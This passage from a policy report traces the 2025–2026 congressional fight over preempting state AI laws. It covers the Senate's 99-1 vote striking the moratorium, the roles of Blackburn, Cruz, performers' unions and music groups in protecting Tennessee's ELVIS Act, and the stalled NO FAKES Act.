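The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), four senators voiced concerns, mostly about free speech: Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and the Republicans Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, subject to some conditions. Lee still thought it might chill lawful speech, and Padilla wanted more work on tailoring the duties of music streaming services, video game developers and platforms of all sizes that host users' material.

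Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid penalties, which can reach $750,000 per work. The takedown procedure partly supports this objection. A performer can demand removal with an electronic signature, but the person who posted the material must sign the reply by hand in front of a notary. A platform that decides to restore the material must wait at least 14 days, and must keep it offline if the performer sues in the meantime.

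Bos also complained that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". One reason is the exceptions that protect the ELVIS Act. A company that releases a cloned voice nationwide would have to comply with both the new federal law and every older state law that the bill leaves in force.

On 30 September 2026, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, said he objected on free speech grounds. He was concerned that the law might cover satire from sites like The Onion, or AI-generated images and videos like those President Trump shares. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it with Blackburn. Coons answered that the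 bill had been through hearings and committee review and was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". In June, Donaldson noted that the House Judiciary Committee had not yet taken up the companion bill. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### SAG-AFTRA and the White House framework

On 20 March 2026, the Trump administration published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which called for uniform national standards and for preempting state AI rules. The White House wanted Congress to turn it into law. Because the plan went well beyond digital replicas, SAG-AFTRA's response to it is a harder test of what the groups would accept.

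SAG-AFTRA welcomed the framework later that month, but in its statement the union applied the words "strongly support" only to the call for a federal law against digital replica abuse with strong First Amendment safeguards. It urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act for that purpose. TheWrap quotes the statement in *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, a headline that suggests the union endorsed the whole framework.

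The union also praised the framework for recognising that American leadership in AI must come with strong protections for human creativity, and that workers must share in AI's benefits. It said performers should secure their share through licensing and collective bargaining. It agreed that the courts should settle disputes over training on copyrighted works "without the need for new legislation".

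The quoted passages do not mention preemption, so they are not evidence that SAG-AFTRA accepted it. The union may have praised just the parts it liked. But nine months earlier it had signed a letter that called the moratorium "particularly reckless", and in these passages it did not make its praise conditional on state laws surviving.

Its position on training is also in tension with the Campaign's letter. If courts are to decide whether AI companies infringed copyright, creators will need evidence of what those companies copied. SAG-AFTRA had joined the Campaign in arguing that state disclosure laws were essential for getting that evidence. Broad preemption could remove those laws, and the NO FAKES Act would not replace them because it covers replicas, not training data.

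In June 2026, Blackburn was negotiating a package with the White House that would preempt state laws on some AI and child-safety subjects, her spokesperson told Roll Call. In return, the package would include the NO FAKES Act, a children's online safety bill and age-verification requirements. Raw Story reported that the effort failed and that Cruz had told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate. The package would have given performers the national right they wanted, but the spokesperson's description did not mention the workplace uses of AI that had most concerned the AFL-CIO's signatories.

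## The failed compromise, the 99-1 vote and the creators' part in it

In the last two weeks of June 2025, the moratorium's chances in the Senate came to depend on Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had defended the ELVIS Act since May. She campaigned against the provision, agreed to a shorter version of it, and abandoned that agreement about a day later. Her stated reasons are the best evidence that performers and songwriters influenced the result. But she was also defending child-safety laws, and conservative activists were urging her to back out.

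### The press conference of 18 June

On 18 June, the day of the AFL-CIO letter, Blackburn and Cantwell held an online press conference with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Cantwell names the ELVIS Act as a law at risk before any from her own state. She also describes constituents who had paid someone posing as the actor Kevin Costner, hoping he would visit. This was a weak example, because such a scheme is covered by ordinary fraud laws, which the moratorium would probably have left in force.

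Blackburn said the moratorium would stop Tennessee from putting the Act into effect. She wanted a national standard but said the states were "standing in the gap" until Congress passed one. The Human Artistry Campaign's signatories had taken much the same position in May.

Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, was more cautious. He praised the Act for protecting the state's creators but spent longer on consumer protection, including cases about using AI to fix meat prices and rents. He thought Tennessee could argue that the moratorium exempted some of its traditional laws, but he worried that AI products would develop beyond what those laws covered and that technology companies would claim immunity for any product with an AI component. Nick Brown, Washington's attorney general, cited his own state's laws on election deepfakes, fabricated sexual images and forged digital likenesses.

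### The agreement and its collapse

By 26 June, the argument over the ELVIS Act was affecting other Republicans. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina told Privacy Daily that he understood the need for uniform rules, but that Blackburn had suggested the text might "deny copyright protections". He was waiting to see whether she and Cruz could settle it. The Act protects voices and likenesses, not copyright, so Graham seems to have relied more on Blackburn's concern than on a close reading of the law. Cynthia Lummis leaned towards Cruz, provided the Act was safe. Steve Daines of Montana saw good arguments on both sides. Chuck Grassley of Iowa leaned towards preemption and did not mention performers.

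Axios reported that Blackburn dropped her plan to file an amendment removing the moratorium when she and Cruz agreed on their five-year compromise on Sunday 29 June. She said the new text would exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cited Politico, she also settled because she thought a deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

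LawAI published its analysis that night, arguing that the exemption probably would not cover the ELVIS Act. Advocacy groups circulated it to Senate leaders the next day. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Their announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, included objections from about two dozen sources. Only two, Songwriters of North America and the Writers Guild of America East, spoke specifically for creative workers. The others included children's advocates, civil liberties groups, road-safety campaigners and the longshore workers' union, which listed the music industry among the workplaces that AI was disrupting.

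Conservative activists were working against the deal at the same time. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a July 2025 report for The Verge, reconstructed the day from interviews:

- **About 8 a.m.** Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump's circle, phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Davis asked to take over the first hour of Bannon's programme, *War Room*, to attack the compromise. He later said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times.
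- **After Davis's appearance.** Bannon spoke to Blackburn. By his account, he told her that his audience would support her and that she did not have to compromise.
- **About 2 p.m.** A Republican-connected technology lobbyist heard that Blackburn would propose removing the moratorium after all.
- **About 6 p.m.** Bannon announced on air that she had withdrawn her support.
- **About 8 p.m.** Blackburn confirmed it.
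- **About 9 p.m.** She filed her own amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as co-sponsor.

Most of this account comes from people who wanted credit for the result. After The Verge published the account, a spokesperson for Blackburn disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal.

In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, Blackburn said that the people most in need of protection did not accept the deal's language, and that it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not name the people who had objected. Axios (2025) linked the deal's collapse to complaints about the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden", the condition LawAI's analysis focused on. According to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*,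 Blackburn did not add to her statement when Politico asked why the deal had failed.

### Two amendments, one vote

The Senate spent that night voting on one amendment to the budget bill after another. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) log for 1 July lists Cruz speaking about AI at 4:04 a.m., voting under way at 4:09, and a result of 99 to 1 at 4:24. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. Two days earlier, he had announced that he would not seek re-election.

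The Senate voted on Blackburn's amendment, No. 2814. It is easy to confuse with Cantwell and Markey's amendment, No. 2763, because Cantwell's office described the two as the same proposal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. But Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists record vote 363 as a vote on Blackburn's amendment. Having a Republican sponsor probably made it easier for other Republicans to support, since most other amendments that night came from Democrats trying to damage the bill.

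Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, co-sponsored amendment No. 2814, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). It also removed the $500 million fund to which Cruz had attached the moratorium. The House could have tried to restore the fund and the moratorium, but it accepted the Senate's text, and the bill became law on 4 July.

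The 99-1 margin greatly overstates how many senators had opposed the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats and independents needed four Republican votes to remove it. Nguyen counted Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky on their side, which made 50, and Collins was the fourth Republican. The Congressional Record (2025) also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a co-sponsor but does not show when during the night she joined. The amendment may therefore have had only 51 or 52 votes before Cruz gave up.

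Once it was clear that he would lose, Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted to remove his own provision. His supporters no longer had a reason to hold out, and Lummis and Grassley also voted to remove it. Trump could have changed this by publicly endorsing the compromise. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", but Davis had been urging the White House to stay silent, and Trump did not endorse it publicly. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had opposed the moratorium, said the measure had looked as if it might survive just hours before 99 senators voted against it.

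On the floor, Cruz said the deal would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He said it protected children and "the rights of creative artists", but "outside interests" had opposed it. Brown and O'Brien reported that he blamed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader, transgender groups and "radical left-wing groups". He left out the Republican governors, legislators and attorneys general who had opposed him. In the quoted remarks, he did not blame musicians or actors, and he presented artists as people his compromise would have helped.

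### How much the creative groups mattered

The likeness exemption is strong evidence that the creators' case had some influence. Cruz had maintained that his original text did not affect the ELVIS Act, yet he agreed to name voice and likeness laws in the exemption to win Blackburn's support. Graham's and Lummis's comments suggest that he had reason to settle the question for other Republicans too.

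Blackburn kept returning to performers after the deal failed. In her floor speech, she said the states were the ones protecting "our entertainers", along with broadcasters, podcasters and authors. She listed the NO FAKES Act among the bills Congress had failed to pass, as quoted by Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Her withdrawal statement the night before mentioned creators but not the NO FAKES Act, the bill they most wanted. In it, she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed measures "like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework".

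Even the populist campaign used some of the creators' arguments. On *War Room*, Bannon and Davis warned that a loophole in the compromise would end legal protections for "kids and content creators". Davis told Nguyen that AI's "oligarchs" wanted to steal every copyright in the world. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republican dissenters objected to deepfake impersonations, threats to jobs and interference with states' rights. The creative unions and music groups had raised all three objections in their letters, but many others had raised them too.

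The evidence that these organisations themselves changed any votes is much weaker. Nguyen and Transformer both described the pressure on Blackburn on 30 June, but neither named a performers' union or a music group as a source. Transformer gave much of the credit to AI safety groups such as Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, while Nguyen's sources credited Bannon and Davis. Creative groups, particularly those in Nashville, may have reached Blackburn privately, and reporters following a fight among Republicans could easily have missed it.

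Republicans had a more obvious reason to listen to state officials than to performers and music groups. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked Senate leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to drop the moratorium. They included the governors of South Dakota (Thune's state), Louisiana (Johnson's), South Carolina (Graham's) and Tennessee. StateScoop also counted letters from 40 attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators, with all 50 states represented. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors" and credited Blackburn with leading the effort.

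Children's advocates were at least as close to Blackburn as musicians were. She had long campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act. Many of the 130 organisations that wrote to the Senate on 30 June worked on children's safety. The bereaved parents who appealed to lawmakers included Megan Garcia, who was suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A later IAPP review concluded that Cruz's dispute with what it called "kids-first" Republicans had apparently derailed the provision.

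The Associated Press report *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) attributed the defeat mainly to conservatives: governors, state lawmakers, Davis, and the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. In it, Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, called hostility to large technology companies "the differentiating factor". Thierer had no reason to flatter the winners, so his view is more useful than Bannon's. But he was describing the party's mood, which does not explain why Blackburn changed her mind that Monday.

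LawAI's analysis is a better explanation of the timing. It appeared after she agreed to the compromise and before she withdrew, and it used the ELVIS Act as its main example, which gave her a specific reason to think Cruz's concession was worthless. According to Transformer, she backed out only when she realised that the text would not protect the laws on children and likeness she cared about. If so, concern about likeness rights helped to decide the outcome, even if the creators' organisations did not. The music industry's most valuable contribution may have been championing the ELVIS Act in Tennessee a year earlier, which gave a Republican senator a home-state law to defend.

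This influence had limits. If the exemption had clearly covered the ELVIS Act and child-safety laws, Blackburn might have kept to the deal. Performers would then have kept their rights over voice and likeness, but the moratorium could still have blocked California's training-data law and many of the workplace rules the unions wanted. Opponents would also have needed another Republican vote. Murkowski might have voted with them, but on Monday morning, when Blackburn was committed to the deal, the moratorium seemed to have enough votes to pass.

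IATSE claimed credit for the result. Its members had demanded that their senators remove the provision, IATSE (2025) said, "and in this fight we prevailed". The union's president, Matthew Loeb, congratulated them on "a hard-fought victory". But the same senators left out the film and television tax measures IATSE also wanted and passed the rest of a bill it condemned. The union's lobbying succeeded only on the moratorium, the one issue where many Republicans agreed with it.

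The RIAA, which had not signed the Human Artistry Campaign's letter in May, made a more modest claim. In an RIAA statement (2025), its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, praised Blackburn and Cantwell for protecting "artists and rightsholders". He also called the vote a "resounding dismissal" of some technology companies' thinking, which infers a lot from a majority that included Cruz. The Campaign thanked the same two senators, according to Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025). Neither group said its own lobbying had been decisive.

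### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption began planning another attempt within days. Representative Brett Guthrie, who had introduced the House text, said he would look for another route. Transformer reported that Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, which had backed the moratorium, said "we're just getting started". Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had opposed the moratorium, also expected the language to return. He told StateScoop that a substantive federal standard might have justified some preemption, but that a promise of future action did not.

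In November 2025, Republican leaders and the White House tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, signed a letter against the attempt. Much of the summer's coalition came back. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among the opponents, alongside Newsom, Sanders and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Negotiators left preemption out of the final bill. As in the summer, SAG-AFTRA won as one member of a large coalition in which Republicans had the decisive votes.

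Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to deny states that had them some of the remaining money from BEAD, the programme Cruz had tried to use six months earlier. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* described the order as prohibiting states from enacting their own AI regulation, which overstates it, since a president cannot repeal or suspend a state statute.

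Performers could still sue under the ELVIS Act and other likeness laws after the order, but a later federal statute could override those laws. Trump asked his advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws, and told them to spare state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. He did not include voice and likeness among the exemptions. The framework that the White House published in March 2026 partly filled that gap by calling for federal protection against unauthorised replicas.

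Congress did not enact the framework that spring. In May 2026 the prevailing view in the White House still favoured "knocking down most state-level AI laws", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, were urging him to have the most powerful models tested before release. AI companies lobbied harder over state laws in early June, but the chances of passing any bill that year were shrinking, according to *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Warren's office.

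A House draft in 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years, a shorter term than in any version of the moratorium. The shorter term would reduce the harm to performers if the draft covered a state law that protects them, but three years is still a long time for a singer whose cloned voice is already circulating. Cruz's objection to the NO FAKES Act on 30 September 2026 left performers still without a national right over digital replicas and dependent on state laws such as Tennessee's.
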